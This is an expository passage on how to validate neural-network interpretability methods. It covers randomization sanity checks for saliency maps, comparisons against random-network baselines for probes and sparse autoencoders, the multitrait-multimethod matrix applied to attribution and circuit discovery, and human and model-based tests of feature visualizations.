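The result of a randomization test also depends on the type of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that integrated gradients kept the structure of an image after they randomized the classifier, but changed when they randomized a text classifier. For text, they added up the scores across the many numbers that represent each word, so little of the input's structure survived. When they left out the multiplication by the input, integrated gradients became sensitive to randomization on images too.

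Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the similarity measures. SSIM, a common one, depends on the covariance between two images. Two heatmaps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so their expected similarity is very low, and the test counts low similarity as success. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps explain why they did so well on the test.

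Binder and colleagues also objected to randomizing the top layers first. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whatever their weights. A faithful heatmap should therefore assign the lake no importance, both before and after the top layers are randomized. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to stay influential after randomization. Suppose every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of the same size. By their theorem, the probability that random weights give the weaker group the larger contribution to a neuron is at most about 3 percent. Some similarity between the heatmaps is therefore correct, and a method could remove it only by becoming less faithful.

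Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. The other randomizes the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the scores rises, so the result doesn't depend on the order of layers or on comparing two images. This second version ranked Guided Backprop above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best across the networks and datasets, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and ε-LRP ranked slightly below randomly generated scores, so the ranking is a poor basis for choosing a method.

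The test is still valid as a yes-or-no check. If the network's behaviour changes and the heatmap doesn't change at all, the heatmap is not an explanation of that network. Binder and colleagues accept the test in this form, and every method that Hedström and colleagues tested passed it.

Passing the randomization test is weak evidence, though. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and then output noise. It would give the same heatmap every time for one network, so it would be perfectly reliable, and an unrelated heatmap once the weights changed, so it would pass the test, but it would explain nothing. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a procedure for reading concepts from a model's neurons, gives such checks a suitably limited role. Two of its nine checks compare a reading with what the arithmetic or the sampling would produce alone, and nobody should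 use a reading that fails either one. The other seven only restrict how the method can be used.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

The problem extends beyond heatmaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper by Maxime Méloux and three co-authors at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, surveys it. Attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For example, researchers have proved that existing methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can succeed on random networks.

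Probing means training a simple classifier, the probe, to predict a label from a network's activations. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe on a random version of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. This is possible because a random network still transmits information about which words it received, and words such as "terrible" reveal the sentiment. The result shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network learned to represent sentiment or uses what the probe found.

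The first part of the remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to BERT with 20 random re-initializations. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were.

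A test with twenty random networks is coarse. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or .048, and if just one random network does as well as the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or .095. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers.

The choice of random network also determines what a positive result means. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The comparison networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, but had random weights elsewhere. Probes still predicted coordinates better from the final layers of the trained model, which supports the claim that the later layers add spatial information to what the embeddings already contain. A comparison with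 completely random networks could not have distinguished this added information from the information in the embeddings.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the removal of such false positives "a very low bar". More broadly, it proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify the questions the explanation should answer, the forms it may take and how to measure its errors. They would then report the best explanation with its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives.

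The choice of alternatives matters when identifying a circuit. Suppose pathways A and B can each produce a behaviour on their own. A circuit containing only one of them will reproduce the behaviour, so this test can't show which pathway the network uses. The network might use A alone, B alone, or either one. Removing A from the full network breaks the behaviour only if the network uses A alone, and removing B breaks it only if the network uses B alone. If the behaviour survives each removal separately but fails when both pathways are removed, the network can use either one. Comparing the circuit with a random network would be much less informative.

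The broader proposal is mostly a framework so far, since the paper's experiments cover only probing. But similar comparisons have already exposed weak evidence for sparse autoencoders. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on language models while holding some of their parts random. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. These restricted autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on the usual measures:

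| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted versions still had some meaning, because the language model was real and the unrestricted parts could adapt to it. But an interpretability score of 0.90 is not evidence that the autoencoder found the model's own features when near-random directions score 0.87.

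### Changing one concept and watching the others

A method that can separate a trained network from a random one might still confuse two concepts within the trained network. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 382,000 training sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (four values, such as news or science). They could also vary how often two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occurred together.

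They applied linear probes and several types of sparse autoencoder to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders separated the concepts well when judged by correlations. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. A probe generally needed about ten features to reach its best accuracy.

Next, they intervened. For each value of each concept, they took the autoencoder feature that correlated with it most, set that feature to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept. Their selectivity score is

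selectivity = size of the effect on the intended value / sum of the sizes of the effects on all values of the other concepts

Because the denominator is a sum, the score can exceed 1 and depends on how many other values there are. A sentiment feature has eight values outside its own concept, so if it affected all of them as strongly as its target, its selectivity would be 1/8, or 0.125. At a selectivity of 0.25, its average unintended effect would be half as large as its intended one.

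The table gives the average selectivity, with the best single feature in brackets. SSAEs are autoencoders trained on the differences between pairs of inputs.

| Autoencoder | Correlation between two values in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
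| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

For ten of the twelve combinations of autoencoder, training correlation and model, even the best feature's unintended effects add up to more than its intended effect. The correlations did not reveal this. Amplifying a feature that responds only to science sentences can still change the model's sentiment.

However, the features did not interfere with each other. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. But effects can add up even when each feature affects both concepts. For example, if one feature raises the log odds of "science" by 2 and of "positive" by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 3, changing both would raise the log odds of "science" by 2.5 and of "positive" by 4. Showing that two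 features don't interact therefore doesn't show that they are independent controls.

The sentences were artificial and there were only four concepts. Five times the maximum activation is also a strong intervention, and a weaker one might affect the other concepts less. On the other hand, tense and sentiment are not very similar, and concepts closer in meaning, such as politeness and friendliness, would probably be harder to separate.

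### Choosing what to compare

The contrast should be difficult enough that a poor method could fail. For the X-ray, comparing the marker with an empty patch of background is too easy, because an edge detector would pass. A better contrast is the letter "L" or "R" that technicians place on the film to show which side is which, because it is also small, bright and near the edge. Yona and Greenfeld's digits and shapes are also difficult enough, since both are in the same image and only the network's task determines which one matters.

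A short procedure is:

1. Choose a second target that resembles the first but that the network should treat differently.
2. Confirm the difference without using the method. For example, erase each object and measure how far the pneumonia output falls.
3. Score the method on both targets in the same way.
4. Compute the relative drop, which is the difference between the scores divided by the score on the first target.

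Suppose erasing the marker lowers the pneumonia output by 0.40 on average and erasing the letter lowers it by 0.02. The method's score is the fraction of X-rays on which the object is among the brightest regions of the heatmap. With invented scores of .80 for the marker and .72 for the letter, the relative drop is

(.80 − .72) / .80 = .10, or 10%

The classifier hardly uses the letter, yet the heatmap highlights it almost as often as the marker. This supports the claim that the method tends to highlight small bright objects near the edge, but not the claim that a highlighted marker shows the classifier relies on it, even though .80 looked like strong evidence on its own. Without the second step, the same 10% would be ambiguous, because similar scores would be correct if the classifier relied on the letter nearly as much as on the marker.

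There is no general threshold for a sufficient drop, partly because the percentage depends on the baseline from which the scores are measured. If both objects scored .70 on networks with random weights, the marker's score of .80 would be .10 above that baseline and the letter's score of .72 would be .02 above it, a drop of 80%. The method would be detecting a real difference, but one that is small compared with its tendency to highlight both objects. An auditor should see both scores and the random-network baseline along with the percentage.

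Whether the gap between the two scores is real also depends on the number of images. If the scores came from separate samples of 100 X-rays each, the standard error of the difference would be about .06, so a gap of .08 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each sample, the standard error would be about .02, and the gap would almost certainly be real, though still far smaller than the difference in what the classifier uses. Even then, we would need to compare several methods on several targets to tell whether the high score for the letter is peculiar to this method.

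## Comparing several targets and several methods in one matrix

When integrated gradients gives similar scores for the marker and the letter, a second method, such as occlusion, helps to show whether the similarity comes from the classifier or from integrated gradients. A tendency peculiar to integrated gradients should not appear in occlusion scores. Campbell and Fiske generalized this reasoning into a procedure that requires at least two traits and two methods, because every score combines a trait with a method. For attribution methods, the traits are targets such as reliance on the marker.

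Results from a single method can mislead. In a 1957 study, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated .64 in interviews, which seemed to support a general attitude to authority. The study also measured both attitudes with a checklist. Attitude to father in the interview correlated only .19 with attitude to boss on the checklist, and the interview and checklist measures of attitude to boss correlated −.10.

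### The four criteria

The smallest possible multitrait-multimethod matrix has two traits and two methods, as in these correlations from a 1956 study of 166 people that Campbell and Fiske reproduce:

| | Intelligence, peer rating | Effort, peer rating | Intelligence, objective measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, peer rating | .66 | | |
| Intelligence, objective measure | .46 | .29 | |
| Effort, objective measure | .46 | .40 | .10 |

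Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading such a table:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. This is the evidence for convergent validity.
2. That correlation should be higher than either measure's correlations with measures that differ in both trait and method.
3. It should also be higher than either measure's correlations with other traits measured by the same method.
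4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods measure them.

The peer ratings of intelligence and effort correlate .46 and .40 with the objective measures of the same traits, which would look respectable on their own. But rated intelligence correlates just as highly with the objective measure of effort, so the study doesn't show that peers can judge intelligence separately from effort. The two ratings also correlate more with each other (.66) than either does with the objective measure of its own trait.

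The table shows method variance where two traits correlate more strongly within one method than across methods. Peer ratings of the two traits correlate .66, compared with .46 and .29 across methods, which suggests that each rater's general impression of a person influenced both ratings. The objective measures correlate only .10, so they show no such effect. This comparison assumes that the measures are about equally reliable, because noise in one measure lowers all its correlations.

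Two methods can also share method variance, for example if both replace missing pixels with the same grey. That raises every correlation between them, including those for the same target. The gap between same-target and different-target correlations is still informative, which is why Campbell and Fiske thought researchers could usually hope only for evidence of relative validity.

Most of the matrices they collected gave poor results. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated .87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel. The reliabilities of the two measures were .83 and .92, so the wheel measurements hardly distinguished hunger from thirst.

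### Choosing the cases

What a matrix of attribution scores can show depends on whether the cases are regions, images or classifiers.

| Cases | Example of two targets | What the methods agree about if same-target correlations are high |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of one image | Evidence for "pneumonia" and evidence for "fracture" | Where the evidence for each class is |
| Images given to one classifier | Reliance on the marker and on the letter | Which images show the most reliance |
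| Classifiers | Reliance on the marker and on the letter | Which classifiers rely on each object most |

The results can point in opposite directions. Suppose two methods score reliance on the marker for three classifiers, using two images for each:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, images 1 and 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 |
| Occlusion, images 1 and 2 | 3, 1 | 5, 3 | 7, 5 |

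Both methods give the classifiers average scores of 2, 4 and 6, so their averages correlate perfectly across classifiers. Within each classifier, the methods rank the two images in opposite orders, so their scores have a correlation of −1. Pooling all six pairs of scores gives a correlation of .45, which describes neither pattern. A hospital choosing between classifiers needs the correlation across classifiers, but that correlation doesn't help a radiologist who wants to know whether the marker influenced one diagnosis.

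The cases also need to be reasonably independent. Sixty classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained network are similar, so they provide less evidence than sixty classifiers trained separately. The same problem arises in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which correlates language models' rankings on every pair of benchmarks. Its cases are the language models, and many language models have similar training data.

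### A worked example with 60 classifiers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 60 image classifiers and wants to measure how much each relies on a watermark, on the texture of the object and on the background. The classifiers label the same photographs, and each photograph has masks for the watermark, the interior of the object and the background.

For integrated gradients, the score for a target is the average size of the attributions in its region. For occlusion, it is the average drop in the predicted class's probability when a grey patch covers the region. The researcher computes each score twice, on separate sets of photographs, and takes the correlation between the two results as the score's reliability.

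The researcher doesn't score each region by its share of the total attribution, because a classifier with a larger share for one region would have less left for the others. This would lower the correlations between targets even if the method could not tell them apart.

In the matrix below, IG stands for integrated gradients. The reliabilities are in brackets and the same-target correlations are in bold.

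| | IG, watermark | IG, texture | IG, background | Occlusion, watermark | Occlusion, texture | Occlusion, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, watermark | (.84) | | | | | |
| IG, texture | .22 | (.82) | | | | |
| IG, background | .25 | .81 | (.83) | | | |
| Occlusion, watermark | **.71** | .12 | .16 | (.85) | | |
| Occlusion, texture | .14 | **.34** | .35 | .19 | (.81) | |
| Occlusion, background | .17 | .36 | **.38** | .24 | .76 | (.83) |

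The comparisons that matter most are easier to see in a smaller table:

| Target | Same target, other method | Highest correlation with another target, other method | Highest correlation with another target, same method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | .71 | .17 | .25 |
| Texture | .34 | .36 | .81 |
| Background | .38 | .36 | .81 |

Watermark reliance passes every comparison. The two methods largely agree about which classifiers use the watermark, and neither confuses it with texture or background.

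These correlations do not establish that texture and background are distinct. The same-target correlations, .34 for texture and .38 for background, are above zero and on their own might count as modest evidence of validity. But integrated gradients' texture score correlates slightly better with occlusion's background score (.36) than with occlusion's texture score. The same-target correlation for background is only .02 higher than this cross-target correlation, a difference too small to interpret with 60 classifiers. The 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of .34 runs from about .09 to .55.

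Texture and background correlate .81 and .76 within each method, close to the highest values that the reliabilities allow, but only .36 and .35 across methods. If the only reason for the overlap were that classifiers that use texture also use the background, perhaps because they respond to surface patterns anywhere in the image, the correlations across methods would be nearly as high as those within each method. Much of the overlap must therefore come from the methods. Occlusion, for example, puts a large grey patch in the image for both targets, so a classifier that handles grey patches badly will score high on both. The patch that covers the watermark is much smaller.

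The matrix does meet the requirement of a consistent pattern, because texture and background correlate more highly with each other than either does with the watermark, whichever methods are used. A consistent pattern among the targets is therefore not enough to show that each target is distinct.

The difference between the targets could also arise because the 60 classifiers vary a lot in how much they use the watermark but little in how much they use texture. A narrow range lowers correlations, and Campbell and Fiske considered unequal ranges a more serious hazard than a range that is narrow for every trait. But a narrow range would normally make the texture scores less reliable too, and they are about as reliable as the watermark scores.

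When two methods disagree about a trait, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering three possibilities: neither method measures it, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. A third method would help distinguish between these. The researcher could replace each background with one from another photograph, replace the object's texture in the same way, and measure how often the predicted label changes. If the results matched those from occlusion but not those from integrated gradients, the problem would probably lie with integrated gradients. If they matched neither, "reliance on texture" might need a narrower definition.

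Even the result for the watermark is limited to the targets in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske point out that social poise is probably easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests, but should also be distinguishable from leadership. Likewise, a watermark is easy to distinguish from a background, so the researcher would learn more by adding a date stamp, which, like the watermark, is small and sits on top of the photograph.

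### Testing the comparisons statistically

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations mostly by eye. They thought summary statistics were inappropriate at that stage, because psychologists should be improving their tests rather than grading them as if they were finished. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, identify three weaknesses in this approach: the correlations include measurement error, the criteria have no significance tests, and the line between trait and method is often unclear.

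Psychologists have tried to solve the first two problems with models that divide each score into a trait effect, a method effect and an error. In the version closest to the original idea, the traits can correlate with one another, and so can the methods. This version often produces no solution or negative variance estimates, even on simulated data designed to fit it. Simpler versions are more stable but restrict the method effects, and experts disagree about which version to use.

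These models also assume that trait and method effects simply add up, so they cannot detect a method that distorts some traits more than others. Marsh and colleagues look for such differences with an older way of dividing up the variance, which needs only averages of correlations. Applied to texture and background in the invented example, the calculation is:

| Source of variance | Calculation | Share |
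|---|---|---|
| Common to both targets and both methods | Average of .36 and .35 | 35.5% |
| Specific to one target | Average of .34 and .38, minus .355 | 0.5% |
| Specific to one method | Average of .81 and .76, minus .355 | 43% |
| Remainder, mostly noise | 1 minus the other three | 21% |

Almost none of the variance is specific to texture or to background, and 43 percent comes from the method. For pairs that include the watermark, the method accounts for only about 8 percent of the variance. A model that gave each method one uniform effect would not capture this difference.

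The 35.5 percent is ambiguous. Campbell and Fiske discuss a similar case, a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with verbal and pictorial questions. One analysis attributed about 61 percent of the systematic variance to a general factor. That factor could have reflected ability common to both subjects or features common to both sets of questions, such as the multiple-choice format. Campbell and Fiske concluded that interpreting it would require adding methods that differed more from each other and traits that were more independent.

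Marsh and colleagues keep the original criteria but apply them to latent variables. They measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, such as separate questionnaire items, and estimate what those indicators have in common. This corrects the correlations between the latent variables for measurement error. The software also gives a standard error for the difference between any two correlations, or between the averages of two groups of them, so each criterion can be tested for statistical significance. They list five criteria, and the fifth is that the correlations between traits should have a similar average size within every method.

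They demonstrated the approach on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, using five traits and, in place of methods, five school subjects. Self-concept in mathematics correlated .51 with self-concept in physics, .35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics and .20 with extrinsic motivation in physics. The same-trait correlation was higher than the other two by .16 and .31, with standard errors of .015 and .012. Over the whole matrix, the average same-trait correlation was .43, which exceeded the average for different traits in different subjects by .28 but the average for different traits in the same subject by only .04.

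Marsh and colleagues also show that treating the subjects as the traits reverses the comparison between same-trait and same-subject correlations, so the advantage of .16 becomes a disadvantage of .16. Swapping traits and methods in the social intelligence data also reverses the result. Researchers should therefore decide before looking at the results whether they want to show that the traits or the methods are distinct.

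The drawback is the amount of data required. Marsh and colleagues recommend more than 200 cases and at least three indicators for each combination of trait and method. They also recommend three or more traits and methods where possible, although two of each is the minimum. The invented study has six combinations, so it would need 18 indicators, which could be scores from three sets of photographs for each combination. It would also need over 200 classifiers instead of 60.

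A researcher can feasibly train 200 small image classifiers, but not 200 separate large language models. They could easily use 200 prompts to a single language model as the cases instead, but the matrix would then show whether the methods agree about prompts, not about models. With only 60 classifiers, the researcher can still resample them many times to see how much the difference between two correlations varies. This gives a rough margin of error but doesn't correct for noise in the scores.

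### The Mechanistic Validity project

Mechanistic Validity, a website last updated in May 2026, applies the matrix to circuits and sparse autoencoder features. It provides a framework for judging claims that part of a network performs a particular computation, but introduces no new measurement methods. Its main pages name no author or institution, and it appears to have no accompanying paper, so readers can judge its proposals only by their arguments and data.

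Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* treats circuits for different tasks as the traits and procedures for finding circuits as the methods. The entries can be correlations between scores or Jaccard indices, so the cases are the components of a single network. For a result to be valid, agreement between methods on the same circuit should exceed the overlap between different circuits found by one method, which should exceed the overlap when both the circuit and the method differ.

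The last part of that rule is wrong if taken literally, because the ideal result would break it. With no method variance, one method's overlap between different circuits would be no higher than the overlap across methods. Campbell and Fiske's criteria don't require it to be higher.

Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* sets thresholds for agreement between two methods. A Jaccard index of at least 0.5 passes, while above 0.6 counts as strong agreement, below 0.3 as weak, and near 0 as failure. These cut-offs don't account for chance agreement, which rises with circuit size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so two random circuits of 26 and 24 heads would have an index of about 0.1, and 0.5 would be well above chance. Two random circuits of 100 heads each would pass with an index of about 0.53.

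The project's rule on independence is more useful. It counts two methods as independent only if they produce different kinds of evidence and don't share their main assumptions. Activation patching and analyzing the network's weights qualify, because patching intervenes on a running network and weight analysis doesn't run the network at all. Replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with averages don't qualify, because both intervene on the network and can go wrong in the same way. For instance, Mechanistic Validity's *Evidence Families* notes that a backup circuit can mislead two causal methods at once.

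The worked example would probably fail this test. The project classifies gradient-based patching as causal evidence, so integrated gradients and occlusion would likely count as the same kind of evidence. Their correlation of .71 for the watermark would then be weaker evidence than agreement between one of them and, for example, a method based only on the weights.

*Construct Validity* also gives two inconsistent tests for applying the matrix. The formula compares agreement on one circuit with the overlap between different circuits found by different methods. The text instead uses the overlap between different circuits found by the same method, which is usually much harder to pass. In the worked example, background narrowly passes the formula's test (.38 against .36) but clearly fails the text's (.38 against .81).

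Two cases with numbers are meant to show what the thresholds look like in practice:

| Circuit | Methods | Jaccard index | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Activation patching and weight analysis | About 0.67 | The project's estimate |
| Subject–verb agreement | Weight analysis and gradient-based patching | About 0 | Observed by the project |

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, researchers found a circuit of 26 attention heads for it in GPT-2 small. The 0.67 appears to come from a hypothetical example elsewhere in Mechanistic Validity, in which weight analysis finds 20 of the 26 heads and 4 others, so the two methods share 20 of 30 distinct heads. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the same circuit puts the index at about 0.61 and adds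 that nobody has reported a systematic comparison. So the only observed result is the one in which the two methods found almost entirely different components.

### How few matrices exist

The case study of the indirect object circuit includes a matrix of two tasks and two methods. The second task is to complete a range of years with a later year. Of the six correlations among the four measurements, only one has a value, the estimate of 0.61. The comparisons between tasks are all blank, so the matrix cannot show whether the two methods agree more about this circuit than they do in general.

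The matrix for sparse autoencoders is even emptier. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of sparse autoencoder features lists two autoencoders trained with different seeds, a probe and an analysis of the weights, but the matrix's only entry is "low-moderate" agreement between the two seeds. Since both seeds use the same method, this agreement is evidence about reliability, not convergent validity. The seed experiments described earlier could replace "low-moderate" with numbers, but those numbers would still be evidence only about reliability.

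The autoencoder matrix also has only one trait, so it could not test discriminant validity even if every cell were full. That test requires a second concept that is easily confused with the first. For a feature that supposedly represents deception, the case study suggests sarcasm and fiction, which also involve statements that aren't literally true.

Complete matrices for interpretability methods seem to be very rare, and there may be none. Most existing work covers only part of one. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods, but not on several targets whose scores should differ. Mueller and colleagues studied four concepts, but their selectivity scores compare the concepts within each method. Campbell and Fiske found the same situation in psychology in 1959, when most studies reported either one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one.

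A first complete matrix for circuits would take little work, because GPT-2 small is a small model and researchers have already published circuits for both tasks in the project's matrix. Someone would have to run activation patching and weight analysis on both tasks, repeat any prompt-based analysis on new prompts, and calculate six overlaps and their chance levels. Two tasks are too few to say much about the methods in general, but the results would show whether these two methods can distinguish one circuit from another.

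## Applying the tests to feature visualization

A person has to interpret a feature visualization before it can be scored, so researchers have mostly measured how well people can predict a unit's responses after seeing its visualizations. To interpret those experiments, we need to know what each kind of picture shows, because two kinds may have different target quantities or may only present the same information differently.

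### How activation maximization works

Activation maximization is the standard way to synthesize a feature visualization. If s(x) is the unit's activation on image x, the goal is

x* = the x that maximizes s(x)

The network's weights stay fixed while the image changes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as

x ← x + η × ∂s/∂x

where η is the step size. The procedure usually starts from random noise, calculates how the activation would change with each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. It finds a local maximum, so different starting images can lead to different pictures.

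The best-known version comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The function s can be one neuron at one position, a whole channel (the same neuron at every position), or the output for a class. The choice of s affects the target quantity. For example, the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely, so Olah et al. preferred to maximize the class score before it is converted to a probability.

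Without further constraints, activation maximization produces mostly noise that the unit responds to strongly but that never occurs in photographs. Researchers suppress this noise with regularizers. Some regularizers penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns the unit still responds to after these changes remain. The strongest regularizers allow only images that a trained image generator can produce. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximization to sparse autoencoder features, with random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels.

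A regularizer can change the picture without any change in the unit. Suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels with values a and b, and the unit computes 3a + b. With a penalty of ½(a² + b²) on large values, the best image is (3, 1). Adding a penalty of ½(a − b)² on differences changes it to about (2.33, 1.67). The second image is smoother only because of the added penalty, so the extra smoothness is method variance. The problem is greatest when the regularizer is an image generator. Olah and colleagues found that generators gave the most realistic pictures, but noted that it may be unclear which parts came from the network being studied and which from the generator.

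### What each kind of picture shows

The main alternative is to search a dataset for the real images that activate the unit most. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe both methods as ways of sampling images. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images. Searching with a threshold m samples from p(x) among images with s(x) > m. Activation maximization returns the single highest point of s(x) − λR(x), where R is the regularizer and λ its strength. Their own method samples from a distribution proportional to

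p(x) × exp(βs(x))

which includes every natural image but gives more weight to those that activate the unit strongly. The number β controls how much more.

A hypothetical unit that responds to dogs shows how much the results can differ. The last four columns give each kind of image's share of the pictures a person would see.

| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Activation | Search, threshold 1 | Search, threshold 3 | Weighted, β = 1 | Maximization without regularizer |
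|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 90% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Distant dog | 8% | 2 | 80% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Close-up of a dog | 2% | 4 | 20% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| Artificial texture | Practically 0% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These differences would remain even with perfect optimization and unlimited data, so the methods differ in what they measure, not only in how they present it. Zhou and colleagues criticize threshold searches for returning mostly images that barely pass, as in the fourth column. Researchers usually show the few strongest images, which have the opposite problem because they represent only the extreme.

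Text labels are a third option. Typically, a language model takes the inputs that activate a unit most and writes a short description of what they have in common. The label relies on the same evidence as the examples and adds a guess about which shared property matters. It can lose information, since some visual patterns are hard to put into words. Zhou and colleagues make the same objection to methods that search for a text prompt whose generated images activate the unit.

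### Early experiments on prediction

The main experiments comparing synthesized and natural images date from 2020 to 2023. They tested the image classifiers and visualization methods of that time, so their exact percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested whether people could tell which of two photographs activated a unit strongly and which activated it weakly. To help them choose, participants were shown nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. These reference images were either photographs or synthesized with the 2017 method.

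With ten participants, accuracy was 82 percent for synthesized images and 92 percent for photographs. Without reference images, it was close to the 50 percent expected by chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72 percent for synthesized images and 91 percent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and accuracy was much the same for units that looked especially easy to interpret as for randomly chosen ones.

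Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. This is reasonable, but their task doesn't show whether people know what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, photographs of whole dogs would lead people to the right answer even if they thought the unit responded to fur.

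In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy activated a unit more. Each condition had 50 workers. Accuracy was about 67 percent with synthesized reference images and 66 to 67 percent with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Without reference images, it was 60 percent. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have given 63 percent.

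Photographs therefore lost their advantage in this task, but synthesized images didn't show the advantage their supporters expected. The margins of error were 3 to 5 percentage points, so a small difference is still possible. People may also have learned different things from each kind of image despite equal accuracy, since those who saw synthesized images were relatively inconsistent with one another in which trials they got right.

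Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the earlier task to test 767 units from nine models and collected over 130,000 responses. Photographs helped people more than synthesized images did for every model. The study also tests convergent validity, because it compares how well people understood each unit with the two kinds of image. The two scores correlated moderately in a few models, but there was no general trend. Whether a unit is interpretable may therefore depend on the visualization method. Noise could explain some of the disagreement, since a score of 80 percent from 30 responses has a standard error of about 7 points.

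### How the network processes synthesized images

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested visualizations without relying on people to interpret them. If a synthesized picture of a cat shows how a network recognizes cats, it should produce activations similar to those from photographs of cats. The researchers measured this similarity in each layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

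In the first two thirds of the layers, visualizations had a similarity score close to 0 with photographs of their own class. The score rose only in the last third. The visualizations therefore activate the right output mostly by a different route than photographs do. The experiment covers one network's output units and the 2017 method, but researchers can run the same check on any new method.

Geirhos and colleagues also modified networks so that their visualizations showed unrelated patterns, while their behaviour on photographs hardly changed. In one case, accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In another, all 512 units in a layer had almost identical visualizations and accuracy didn't change. This is possible because synthesized images differ so much from photographs that a network can respond to the two differently. A visualization is therefore weak evidence about a model whose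 developer might want to hide something. Searching a dataset for the images that most activate a unit doesn't fully solve this problem, because other researchers have shown that developers can manipulate those results too.

A more basic limit is that a unit's maximum and minimum don't determine how it responds to other inputs. Suppose two units respond to a brightness x between 0 and 1, one with x¹⁰ and the other with 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so activation maximization gives the same pictures for both. At a brightness of 0.5, however, the first unit's activation is about 0.001 and the second's is about 0.999. Geirhos and colleagues prove that even if we know a unit belongs to a neural network, knowing its maximum and minimum doesn't guarantee that we can tell whether a new input will activate it strongly or weakly.

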